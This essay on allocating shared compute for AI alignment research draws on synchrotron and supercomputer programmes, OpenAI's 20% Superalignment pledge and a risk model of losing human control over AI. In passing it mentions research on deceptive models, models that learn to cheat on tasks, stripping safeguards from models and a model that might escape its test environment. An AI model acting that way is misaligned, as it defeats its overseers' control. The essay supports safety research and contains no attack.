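Some research consists of many small experiments, each depending on the result of the last. A team that had to write a new proposal for every step would spend years waiting. ESRF therefore lets three or more independent research groups with similar needs apply together as a block allocation group (BAG). According to ESRF's *BAG Proposals*, a BAG normally gets up to 18 shifts every six months, on no more than two beamlines. Its members decide among themselves whose samples to measure, and they don't have to share their results with one another. They report to ESRF every year. Approval lasts two years at first and four at most, after which the group has to apply again from the beginning.

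The arrangement also saves reviewers' time. ESRF's *Highlights 2021* estimates that the groups' applications replaced around 100 standard proposals. Structural biologists have used such groups at ESRF for two decades, and in 2023 their field received 83% of the shifts it requested, compared with 47% for all other fields combined. The groups may explain part of that gap, since their members settle many priorities before requesting time, but the structural biology beamlines may also have had more time available. Martinez-Criado lists more shared access of this kind among ESRF's aims, along with AI tools for reviewing proposals and allocating time.

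Group allocations would suit alignment research well. If several groups studying deceptive models shared 500,000 chip-hours from a host every six months, they would have enough for 25 training runs like Geodesic's and could choose each run after seeing the results of the previous one. Under telescope-style review, they would have to describe most of those runs in advance or wait for another call.

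A few established groups could take most of the time and keep newcomers out. To guard against this, ESRF says that long commitments of all kinds should not normally exceed 30% of the time on any beamline, and it lets researchers outside a group submit standard proposals in the same field. Members cannot submit separate proposals for work that the group's allocation already covers. ESRF can also end an allocation if the group's output is poor or if it looks weaker than competing proposals, though normally not in the first two years. These protections would be more important in alignment, where a group's members could all share one view of which problems matter and never give compute to anyone who disagreed.

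### Staff who help visitors

Unlike astronomers who win time on JWST, synchrotron users often work at the facility in person, bringing their own samples and sometimes their own equipment. A five-day visit leaves little time to learn how a beamline works, so beamline scientists train them and help them run the experiment. Some APS users mail their samples to the facility, where staff collect the data for them. At LCLS, a staff member helps promising teams work out their technical requirements before the schedule is final.

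The APS requires some of this help. It expects partners to employ at least two staff per beamline, unless they can show that fewer are enough. During general users' time, partner-owned beamlines must give visitors the same technical support as they give their own members. A similar rule at an AI facility would help outside alignment researchers, who could otherwise lose most of a million-chip-hour award to software failures that an in-house engineer could fix in an afternoon.

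Beamline scientists also have a lot of influence over who gets in. They comment on proposals and choose the rapid-access experiments, and many do their own research in the 20% of time that the APS keeps for staff. They can ask the allocation committee to refuse a particular visitor, but the APS makes them give their reasons in writing, and its deputy director decides any appeal. The staff of an AI facility might be competing with visitors to publish first, or working on the host's next product, so visitors there would need at least as much protection.

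### Checks for feasibility and hazards

Panels judge whether an experiment is worth doing, and the facility's own scientists judge whether the instrument can do it. LCLS checks feasibility while its panels are reading proposals, and can remove a proposal before the panels meet. It has more reason than STScI to check early, because visitors can propose new samples and changes to the instrument. At SOLEIL, a synchrotron near Paris, the beamline manager discusses possible changes with the applicants before recommending that an unworkable project get no time, according to the facility's *Ranking of proposals*.

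Safety is a separate decision. ESRF's Safety Group gives every proposal a colour, as ESRF's *Safety for Users* describes. Green, yellow and red all mean approval, at rising levels of risk. Blue means the group needs more information before ESRF can schedule the experiment, and black means refusal. Once the experiment has a date, the group checks again, looking at the particular samples the team plans to bring.

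A high grade from the panel cannot overrule a refusal on safety grounds. ESRF sorts biological samples into four risk classes. It accepts class 1, which cannot make people ill, and allows class 2 only under a strict protocol and where the chance of contamination is negligible. A proposal to study live samples of a class 3 germ, which can cause serious illness, would fail even if every reviewer gave it 5.5 out of 5.5. Reviewers excited by an experiment are badly placed to decide how much risk other people in the building should bear, and few of them know the facility's ventilation or French safety law. ESRF also checks samples on arrival, however good the science. If a uranium sample's measurements differ from what the sender declared, ESRF sends it back at the sender's expense.

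The check covers everyone. ESRF's *Preparing for your Experiment* applies the same approval procedure to academic visitors, paying companies and ESRF's own researchers.

An AI facility would need a similar separation, because some of the most informative alignment experiments involve making a model behave badly on purpose. Geodesic did this on a small scale when it trained a model on stories of misbehaving AI. Alignment experts could judge what such an experiment would teach, but a security team could better judge whether the model could escape its test environment. That team could ask for an isolated machine or a smaller model, or refuse the experiment. It would also have to check the host's own training runs and those of paying customers, which may well carry more risk than any safety project.

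Hazards are harder to classify in AI. ESRF takes its biological classes from French law, and staff can usually look up a sample's class before it arrives. AI experiments have no equally settled scale, and researchers may run one to find out whether a model is dangerous. A vague standard would also let a host block research that might embarrass it. This would be harder if the host had to give written reasons and allow appeals, as the APS does for visitors its staff want to exclude.

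### Publish or pay

Academic visitors normally pay nothing for beam time, but they have to publish their results. According to Diamond Light Source's *In Details*, companies that agree to publish can go through the same peer review as academics. A company that wants to keep its results private pays for the beam time and any services it uses. The APS has the same rule. When a user does private work on a beamline run by a partner, the user pays the APS its standard rate and the partner cannot add a surcharge, so partners can't profit by reselling time on a public machine.

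Under this bargain, the host only has to check whether a visitor's results are published, not whether the visitor's motives are academic or commercial. Some companies use both routes. Rolls-Royce pays for some private work at Diamond, but much of its beam time comes through university collaborations that publish openly, according to the *Socio Economic Study Report Diamond Appendix*. ESRF also releases the underlying data after three years, compared with the one year common at observatories.

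Commercial customers pay for speed as well as secrecy. Dey and colleagues report that these customers get priority in scheduling, and in the PETRA III trial their requests go to the top of the queue. How much this delays academics depends on how much time the facility sells. In Gan's starting scenario for AI compute, customers use nine times as much compute as safety researchers, so giving customers priority could push every safety project to the back of the queue.

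Publish-or-pay would suit groups such as Geodesic, which want to publish everything anyway. It would work badly for a team that discovered a cheap way to strip the safeguards from a widely used model, because the team would have to publish a dangerous method or pay for its chip-hours. At the APS, the deputy director reviews proposals for classified and other confidential research that ordinary panels cannot assess, and the time comes from the director's 5%. An AI host could use a similar process for dangerous safety findings and waive the fee, as long as someone outside the team agreed that the results should stay private.

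## How national supercomputers and AI compute programmes make awards

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns two of the world's fastest supercomputers for open research: Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. They are the closest precedent for a shared frontier AI facility, because DOE awards time on the machines themselves, and some recipients use it to train AI models.

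A supercomputer is made up of many computers, called nodes, and awards are counted in node-hours. Frontier has 9,856 nodes with four GPUs each. If one of those GPUs does a third of the work of an H100, which is a rough guess, one of Geodesic's training runs would take about 15,000 node-hours on Frontier, and its four-model study about 60,000.

### Three routes to the same machines

DOE divides supercomputer hours by purpose before anyone ranks proposals. It currently splits them among INCITE, an open competition; ALCC, a competition tied to DOE's mission; and a share that the laboratories' computing directors control (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*).

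| | INCITE | ALCC | Directors' discretionary time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours | Up to 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Purpose | High-impact research in any field | DOE's mission, national emergencies, new users | Preparing for larger awards, laboratories' own priorities |
| Who decides | Laboratory managers, using outside panels' rankings | DOE programme managers, after outside review | Computing centres' directors |
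| Size of award, in node-hours | Usually 500,000 to 2 million | At most 2 million on Frontier or Aurora | Typically 15,000 to 20,000 on Frontier |
| Deadline to start | 7½ months | 5 months | Applications at any time |

INCITE, short for Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment, works much like a telescope call. Teams anywhere in the world can submit a 15-page case, with a table that ties each block of hours to a result. Panels of outside experts, one for each discipline, judge the proposals. INCITE assigns three reviewers to each proposal, and the panel discusses every proposal (INCITE, 2024), whereas JWST's panels discuss only about the top third. This is feasible because INCITE gets far fewer proposals. Its reviewers can see who is applying, since they also assess the team's qualifications.

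The laboratories' managers make the awards, starting from the panels' rankings. They can give a team less time than it asked for, to fit in more projects. Many simulations are still useful at a smaller scale, but some AI experiments aren't. If Geodesic had received half its hours, it could have trained two models instead of four and would have lost half of its comparison.

For 2026, INCITE accepted 75 of 142 proposals. Researchers requested 82 million node-hours on Frontier and received 37 million, a ratio of 2.2:1. The ratio on Aurora was 1.8:1. The average award on Frontier was 827,000 node-hours, enough for about 55 of Geodesic's runs. INCITE's acceptance rate was far higher than JWST's, but Berrill and colleagues also report that 88% of the proposals were meritorious, so about 50 meritorious proposals were rejected. Several winners are building AI models. INCITE (2025) lists a million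 node-hours on Aurora for models of materials, and 1.3 million for a company, Qubit Pharmaceuticals, to develop models for drug design.

Some of INCITE's rules would suit alignment research badly. Awards can last three years, but teams must apply for renewal each year, and INCITE has turned some down because their work had changed direction. An alignment team may need to change direction if its first experiment shows that the behaviour it planned to study doesn't occur. INCITE also discourages "umbrella" proposals, in which several groups with loosely related projects apply together. It prefers proposals that reflect a field's agreement on how to attack a problem. Alignment researchers would have trouble reaching such an agreement, which ESRF's group allocations don't require.

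Under INCITE, companies that want to keep their results private pay the full cost, as they do at synchrotrons, but their proposals go through the same peer review as everyone else's. Paying customers at PETRA III skip that review. A frontier AI host could copy INCITE's rule to stop customers from paying to get compute ahead of safety researchers, although it would probably lose some customers.

DOE's ASCR office runs the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC). Outside experts review the science, but programme managers from across DOE choose the winners. According to DOE's *Proposal Submission Information*, the managers weigh scientific merit, relevance to DOE's mission and whether the project would bring new people to large-scale computing. For the year from July 2026, DOE's *Call for Proposals* offered an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora, plus time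 on two smaller machines. In the previous round, DOE awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects (*Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time*, 2025).

DOE's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limits each project to 2 million node-hours on Frontier, a tenth of ALCC's total there, and ALCC does not review requests above the cap. INCITE has no fixed cap. A similar per-project limit on a safety floor would stop one large project from using it up, but it could also exclude the only experiment big enough to test a method on a frontier model.

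A government that wanted more safety research could use a route like ALCC without changing the open competition. It would add safety to the mission and let its programme managers choose projects accordingly. But a later government could remove safety just as easily, and the panels would have no say.

Newcomers can get time most quickly through discretionary awards. At Oak Ridge, a council reviews requests year-round with help from independent referees, according to the facility's guide *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* A typical award would cover one Geodesic run. Discretionary projects get medium priority, whereas INCITE and ALCC projects get high priority. The same 10% of time also supports the laboratories' own strategic programmes, so outsiders compete with the host laboratory for it.

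### A reserved share inside an open competition

Since 2022, INCITE has committed 10% of its time to researchers who finished their doctorates less than ten years ago and have never led an INCITE project. This is the closest equivalent in DOE's system to a minimum share reserved for safety research. Applicants tick a box on the form. The panels grade their proposals like any others, with instructions not to favour them, and the managers then consider the good ones separately.

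In the 2026 round, 13 of 37 early-career applicants (35%) won time, compared with 53% of all proposals. They received 16% of the hours, more than the promised 10%. The reserve may therefore have made little difference that year, because enough early-career proposals might have won without it. It would matter more in a year when early-career proposals ranked poorly, because the managers would have to select from further down the ranking to fill the 10%, though only from proposals that the panels considered meritorious.

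A host could run a safety floor in the same way, with one set of panels, one standard of quality and a separate decision at the end. It would then not need a large pool of specialist safety reviewers. But the panels might find safety proposals dull or speculative compared with, for example, a new model for designing drugs. Checking that a proposal is safety research would also take more judgement than INCITE needs to check the date on a doctorate.

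### Proving that the code is ready

An average INCITE award is worth several million dollars, so DOE wants evidence that the team can use it. Experts in high-performance computing review each proposal separately from the science panels. INCITE (2026) has them rate a project on a five-step scale:

- Ready: the code already runs efficiently at scale on the machine, and the team can begin immediately.
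- Mostly Ready: the team can be running efficiently within a month.
- Approaching Ready: minor technical problems remain, and the team can fix them in under three months with normal support.
- Less Than Ready or Aspects Not Appropriate: the work may not need the machine, or the code needs at least six months of further work.
- Not Ready or Not Appropriate: the work doesn't need the machine, the code can't run efficiently at scale and the team has no plan to fix it, or the proposal lacks a clear plan or enough data to judge.

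Teams usually make their case with scaling tests. In a strong-scaling test, they run the same job on more and more nodes and see how much faster it finishes. Going from N₁ nodes to N₂ changes the running time from T₁ to T₂, and the efficiency is

E = (N₁ × T₁) / (N₂ × T₂).

A training run that takes 80 hours on 100 nodes uses 8,000 node-hours. If the same run takes 12.5 hours on 800 nodes, it uses 10,000 node-hours, an efficiency of 0.8. The team gets its answer in half a day instead of more than three days, but uses 25% more compute. In a weak-scaling test, the team makes the job bigger as it adds nodes, and the running time should ideally stay the same.

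A good technical rating isn't enough to win an award. The panels first identify the most important proposals, and the managers then check whether those projects are ready. If a strong project isn't ready, they may offer it discretionary time so the team can improve the code and reapply. Winning teams also get help from a staff scientist who knows the machine, much as synchrotron users get a beamline scientist. This help would be valuable to a small alignment group with no engineers of its own, but it comes after the award, too late for the scaling tests the group has to produce beforehand.

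The reviewers also ask whether a project needs such a large machine. A team can show this by using at least 20% of the machine for its main runs, which on Frontier means nearly 2,000 nodes, or almost 8,000 GPUs. Projects can also qualify through heavy use of data or a need for special hardware. INCITE is wary of proposals made up of many small, separate runs, because a smaller machine could often do them in a reasonable time. It also steers requests below 20% of the average award towards ALCC or discretionary time unless the team makes a strong case. On Frontier that threshold is about 165,000 node-hours, nearly three times what Geodesic's whole study would need.

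Copying this test would exclude a lot of alignment work from a frontier AI facility. Training four small models and comparing them doesn't require thousands of chips at once, and neither do many experiments on a finished model. The team might still need the facility because it may be the only place that holds the model. A sensible readiness test for AI would therefore accept needing a particular model, as well as needing a big machine, as a reason to use the facility. It would still check whether the team's code works, since a bug can waste 20,000 chip-hours even on a small experiment.

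### What happens to unused hours

A winning team may leave its hours unused for months while it hires someone or fixes its code. Other teams run out early. NERSC, in Berkeley, is a third DOE computing centre. Its *Allocation Reductions* reports that 24% of projects had used at least 90% of their initial GPU awards by 1 October 2024, while only 40% were on pace to use that much by the end of the year.

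DOE's centres therefore take some of the unused time back. ALCC has two checkpoints a year, set out in DOE's *Allocation Reduction Information*:

| Date | Share of award used | Cut to the unused balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Under 10% | 25% |
| 1 November 2026 | 10–25% | 15% |
| 1 March 2027 | Under 25% | 50% |
| 1 March 2027 | 25–50% | 25% |

For example, a team with a million node-hours that has used only 80,000 by November loses a quarter of the remaining 920,000, or 230,000. If it has used 300,000 in total by March, it has 470,000 left and loses a quarter of that, or 117,500. It has then lost more than a third of its award because of its slow start. Teams get a reminder two weeks before each cut and can ask in writing for an exemption.

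INCITE's rules on unused time at Argonne are more lenient in spring and can be stricter in autumn. Under ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, a project that has used less than 10% of its award by 1 September can lose up to 75% of what is left. The centre discusses each case with the team before making any cut.

A safety floor depends heavily on where recovered hours go. NERSC returns them to the reserve of the DOE programme that awarded them, and that programme's managers give them to other projects. If an AI host followed this rule, one safety team's unused hours would go to another safety team. If it returned them to a general pool instead, each delay would move compute from safety work to capability work. The host would then have a reason to cause delays, for example by taking months to approve access to a model while the team's chip-hours expired. The fairest rule would keep hours from expiring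 while the host was delaying the work.

### Lighter review for smaller requests

Many programmes match the amount of review to the size of the request, because a 15-page proposal and a panel meeting make sense for a multimillion-dollar award but are far too much for a student who needs one GPU for a week.

ACCESS, a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), allocates time on computers at universities and research centres. When it opened in 2022, it had four tiers. Explore, the smallest, required little more than an abstract, and Discover required one page. Accelerate required up to three pages, which reviewers judged for scientific merit. Only Maximize, the largest, required a full proposal of about ten pages and review by a panel that met twice a year. Successful applicants received credits, which they could exchange for time on whichever machine suited their work. A team could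 begin with a few test runs and move up a tier once it had results to show.

The first step is easy for those who qualify, but ACCESS (2025) requires the lead researcher to be affiliated with a US institution and to have an institutional email address. Geodesic, in Cambridge, UK, could not lead a project there, and neither could an independent researcher in California with only a personal email address.

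The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in 2024 as a pilot led by NSF, with compute from government machines and company donations. It has offered short start-up awards with lighter review than its full research projects. Unusually, its first call for research proposals covered only safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including work on aligning models with social values. Limiting a call to this topic protects safety researchers from competition with other fields, but that protection ended when the pilot opened to many other subjects.

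EuroHPC, a partnership that buys supercomputers for the European Union and its member countries, has made its tiers especially simple for companies that want to develop AI. Under a scheme it introduced in 2025, they could request up to 5,000 GPU-hours with little more than an eligibility check, or up to 50,000 after a quick technical review. Outside experts reviewed larger requests. One training run like Geodesic's would fit in the middle tier, but the full study would need expert review.

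Fixed thresholds like these give applicants a reason to split their work. Geodesic could ask for its four models in four requests, each small enough for light review, even though the results are useful only together. A host could prevent this by adding up a team's requests over the past year. It would also need to cap the total awarded through the light tiers, or many small projects could use up the safety floor before any large proposal reached a panel.

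### The UK's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) links Isambard-AI in Bristol with Dawn, a smaller supercomputer in Cambridge. DOE developed its allocation system over decades, but the UK has had to improvise. On 30 June 2025, as Isambard-AI neared full operation, the government gave researchers one week to apply for time, using a form with 17 questions. According to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), an independent panel of AI researchers would judge the answers "rapidly".

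The panel looked for ambition or an opportunity that depended on Isambard-AI, a fit with the government's priorities, and evidence that a lack of compute rather than expertise was holding the team back. Applicants also had to have used GPUs for frontier AI research before. This requirement is much lighter than DOE's readiness test and involves no scaling curves, but it still favours groups that have already had compute. The one-week application window also favours groups with an idea ready to submit.

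A second call, in November 2025, gave applicants a month to apply for awards of 200,000 or 1 million GPU-hours, enough for 10 or 50 of Geodesic's runs. The larger award would use all of Isambard-AI for nearly eight days. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) describes a panel of AI researchers, other scientists and computing experts, and adds ethics and responsible research to the criteria.

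Neither call named AI safety as a priority. The June call listed fundamental AI research (especially robots and other embodied systems), biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. The November call listed materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI systems that carry out scientific research. An alignment team could have tried to fit under fundamental AI research in June, but only if it belonged to a university or a public research organisation. Charities and companies could apply in November, but the list had no obvious place for alignment.

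The calls therefore don't specify how much of the resource goes to safety research. A partnership with AISI, like Geodesic's, may be a more realistic route to compute, because AISI staff know the field and can act without waiting for a call. However, a team whose work AISI doesn't favour would have to compete in calls that barely mention safety.

### Compute grants for safety researchers

Safety researchers can also seek compute from charities and companies, which decide for themselves what to support. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, has given outside researchers free time on a cluster of 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for projects on topics it approves. Running all year, the cluster would supply about 700,000 chip-hours. An H100 is roughly two to three times as fast, so all the projects on the cluster would share enough compute in a year for 12 to 18 of Geodesic's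 runs.

Thinking Machines, an AI company in San Francisco, offers individual grants for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), it promises up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Suggested topics include safeguards that survive further training, models that learn to cheat on their tasks, and narrow training that causes misbehaviour in unrelated situations. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $50,000 would buy 20,000 chip-hours. This matches one of Geodesic's runs, but Geodesic trained its models from scratch, which Tinker isn't built to do.

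The company's list leans towards problems it faces itself, since it had recently released two open-weight models. This doesn't make the research less useful, and the company says it will consider other ideas. But a researcher who thought nobody should release such models might reasonably wonder how the company would judge a proposal that aimed to show this.

Nvidia has made by far the largest pledge. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the company will provide computing capacity over five years, worth an average of $50 million a year. It will support the projects BOLD (led by Oxford University) and SOFAIR (led by University College London), as well as work at Imperial College London. The planned research covers the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and defences against real-world threats. As of October 2026, Nvidia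 had not settled which British cloud companies would provide the compute or on what terms.

At the same assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $50 million would buy 20 million chip-hours a year, about 40% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. A higher price, or counting the pledge at list prices, would reduce that amount. The report names the lead institutions and describes no open competition, so a small group elsewhere may have to join one of their projects to benefit.

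Frontier developers work at a much larger scale. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars for up to a million of Google's AI chips. Isambard-AI has 5,444 chips. The two kinds of chip differ, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. If Anthropic gave safety research 5% of those million chips, the share in Gan's starting scenario, its own safety staff would have about nine times as many chips as Isambard-AI.

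A small share of a very large facility could therefore be worth more than every grant described here. If a facility had a million chips, reserving a minimum of 1% of their time for safety research would supply about 88 million chip-hours a year, more than four times what Nvidia's pledge would buy at $2.50 an hour.

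## Who sets the share for safety research, and whether it binds

A share of a large facility's time helps safety researchers only if someone sets it aside and the host delivers it, and peer review does neither. A panel can rank forty safety proposals without deciding whether the facility should give time to five of them or thirty.

### Guaranteed time

Observatories settle the size of a category by negotiation, usually before anyone writes a proposal. A group of universities may spend a decade building a spectrograph, and the observatory compensates them partly with guaranteed time, a number of nights or hours set by their contract. NASA and its partners promised about 16% of JWST's first three cycles to scientists who had helped build the observatory. These scientists chose their targets before the first open call, and nobody else could propose to repeat their observations.

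Chile has a similar arrangement because its mountains are good sites for telescopes. Astronomers at Chilean institutions get about 10% of the time on the large foreign telescopes there.

The 16% and 10% shares came from bargaining, not from a panel's judgment of the scientifically correct amount. The builders and the Chilean government each had something the observatories needed, and they asked for time in return. At an AI facility, a chipmaker or a company that contributed a trained model could bargain in the same way. Alignment researchers have much less to trade, so whoever pays for the facility would have to bargain for them before any panel meets, just as DOE divides its hours between INCITE and ALCC before its panels meet.

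### What a floor changes

Suppose a facility has 100 million chip-hours a year. Capability teams request 760 million and safety teams 40 million, so capability research makes up 95% of the demand. If the facility divides hours in proportion to requests, as JWST does between its panels, safety research gets 5 million chip-hours, enough for 250 training runs like Geodesic's. If the capability teams then double their requests, safety research drops to 2.6 million chip-hours, or 128 runs. The table compares this with a 25% floor for safety research.

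| | Safety research gets | Safety oversubscription | Capability research gets | Capability oversubscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours follow requests | 5 million | 8:1 | 95 million | 8:1 |
| The same, after capability requests double | 2.6 million | 15.6:1 | 97.4 million | 15.6:1 |
| 25% floor | 25 million | 1.6:1 | 75 million | 10.1:1 |
| 25% floor, after capability requests double | 25 million | 1.6:1 | 75 million | 20.3:1 |

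The floor would take 20 million chip-hours from the capability teams, about a fifth of what they had. Safety teams would get five of every eight hours they asked for, while capability teams would get one in ten. Some safety proposals would win time they could never have won in an open pool.

Safety teams might also ask for less than the floor, at least early on. If they requested only 15 million chip-hours, 10 million would sit idle. The host could lend those hours to capability teams for short jobs, provided a safety team could reclaim them within a week. Lending them to a three-month training run would be riskier, because nobody is likely to stop an expensive run to make room for a small group of outsiders.

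A minimum share for safety research can also easily become a maximum. To avoid this, a host could let safety proposals that don't receive reserved hours compete for the other 75 million, much as INCITE's early-career researchers can win more than their reserved share.

### The AI Futures Project's minimums

The most detailed proposal for a safety floor applies to AI companies, not a shared facility. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare ways to "pace", or deliberately slow, AI research carried out by AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas that it calls tentative and put together in about a week. Under this proposal, the government would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers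 and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

Moving from Gan's starting scenario to these minimums would cut capability research by 90% and multiply safety research by five. Most of the cut comes from the customer minimum. If the only minimum were 25% for safety, a company could take the extra compute from its customers and leave its capability research unchanged.

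The safety minimum would start much lower, at around 5%. The AI Futures Project chose a figure low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. Regulators would fix problems with the rules at that level and then raise the minimum towards 25%. The group also wants companies and the government to try out a minimum of 5–20% now. It would want the strictest limits later, when AI systems can fully automate software engineering.

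Outside auditors with extensive access to each company would check the split. They would require the company to publish its safety work, so they wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. They would also check that the customers are real. Otherwise, a company could supply compute to a friendly firm, have it generate training data and buy the data back, while counting the hours as serving customers. The proposal therefore bans companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

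A company could also meet its safety minimum by giving compute to outside safety non-profits. This could matter a lot to a group like Geodesic, but the company would still choose the recipient and might prefer a non-profit that never criticises it.

None of this explains why the figure should be 25%. Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve the same percentage for their broader category of foundational work, and Gan mentions a 2024 call for at least a third of AI research budgets. The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) bases its 25% on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. Nuclear plants are a weak guide, because nuclear engineers mostly know which safety systems to buy, while alignment researchers are still trying to find out what would work. The percentages are better understood as opening bids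 in a negotiation, and Chile's 10% was also reached by negotiation.

### Gan's model of who should pay

Extra safety compute has to come from somewhere. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to ask whether customers or capability research should give it up. The model covers one company during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its monthly risk is

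λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the risk from each month spent with models of a given capability, v is how fast capability is rising, and k is the risk from each step up in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both kinds of risk. Slowing down means more months at each level, which adds to the risk from h but also gives S more time to grow. Adding up λ over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed that probability is 75%, so H is about 1.39.

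In the model, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns a certain amount just by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, s. Compared with the starting share of 5%, safety knowledge grows at a relative speed of

y = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%).

Tripling the share to 15% therefore speeds up learning by only about 37%. A regulator chooses the split that minimises the probability of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, and no level of capability can arrive more than a year late. These are some of the results:

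| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Capability research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Customers pay, most safety research early | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |

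The third rule is the best constant split only if customers cannot use more than 45% of the compute, even after the takeoff period ends.

That condition leads to Gan's main result. Once the takeoff period is over, the company no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can use all of that compute, they lose a lot for each month that slower capability research prolongs the takeoff. If they can't, they lose much less. In the baseline, the break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff period. Above it, the extra safety compute should come from customers, and below it, capability research should contribute as well.

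The threshold falls to 43% if the value of extra service to customers declines more slowly than in the baseline, and rises to 240% if it declines faster. Capability research should contribute however much compute customers can use if the threshold is above 100%, or if capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute. Gan points out that, according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability research alone may be below 64%.

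The fall from 75% to 51% is an output of this model, and nobody has observed anything like it. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another judgement in that example. The results change if one assumes that alignment research achieves little or that the starting risk is much lower. With a starting risk of 25%, the same kind of rule lowers the risk to 14%.

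The timing result is useful even if the percentages are doubtful. Safety knowledge gained early lowers the risk at every later stage, so the best customer-funded rule puts more than a third of compute into safety at the start and cuts this to 5% by the halfway point in capability. The AI Futures Project would start near 5% and increase it. A host could follow both approaches by working out the rules in a small pilot, well before the dangerous period, and then starting that period with a large floor. If it waited until the danger was obvious to test a 5% floor, safety researchers would get the least compute when it could do the most good.

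A public facility with no customers would have a simpler choice, since more safety compute would have to come from capability research. It would still face the problem of enforcing the split, which the model leaves out. Gan assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the split, and that the company has no aims of its own.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI has already shown how a promised share can fail. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team would be the company's main bet, and other teams would contribute.

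The promise covered less than a fifth of OpenAI's future compute, because it left out everything the company secured after July 2023. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a person familiar with the team's work said that nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the fourth. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20% of the original capacity in each of the four years would come to 3.7% of all the compute the company had over that period, and 5% in each year to 0.9%.

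About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its compute never came close to the promised 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said it came from the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned the team down. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

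The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said it had been a problem from the start. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so the exact amount is still unknown. Leike's public statement does support their claim that the team was short of compute.

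A few months later, US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what the real percentage was (*Letter to OpenAI*, Office of Senator Brian Schatz). OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise over multiple years (*OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, BNN Bloomberg, 2024). In a post reproduced in NDTV's article of the same title, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company".

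"Safety efforts" is a much broader category. The original announcement had described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer, but "safety efforts" could easily include that existing work, and could also include monitoring models for bad behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's own estimate of the compute its new monitoring uses. If a host's monitoring added 20% to all of its other computing, it would make up a sixth of the total. Monitoring alone would then almost meet a loosely worded 20% floor, without any alignment research.

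The original four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. The team that expected the compute no longer exists, and the announcement gave it no way to object. Its leaders could complain to the executives who were refusing their requests, or resign.

### A host with its own use for the chips

STScI would gain nothing by taking 40 hours away from a team that studies planets, but an AI host that keeps its promise continually gives up compute it could sell or use itself. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the 25 million chip-hours in the earlier example would sell for $62.5 million a year. The host's own researchers might value that time even more if they expected a competitor to release a better model first. The pressure to break the promise would be strongest while AI was advancing fastest, which is probably when alignment researchers would most need the time.

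AI companies sometimes put safety ahead of speed. Gan notes that Anthropic, in its registration statement for investors, describes delaying releases so that safety measures could keep up. But a company that delays a model protects its customers and reputation. It benefits much less from an outsider's experiment, especially one that might show that the model is unsafe.

An advantage of DOE's arrangement is that the laboratories that run the machines don't set the split between programmes. An AI facility could copy this by having its funders set the floor, so that the managers of the capability programme couldn't lower it. The funders might also want faster progress, but a charter could at least require them to vote publicly and give a year's notice before reducing the floor. Many running projects would finish during that year.

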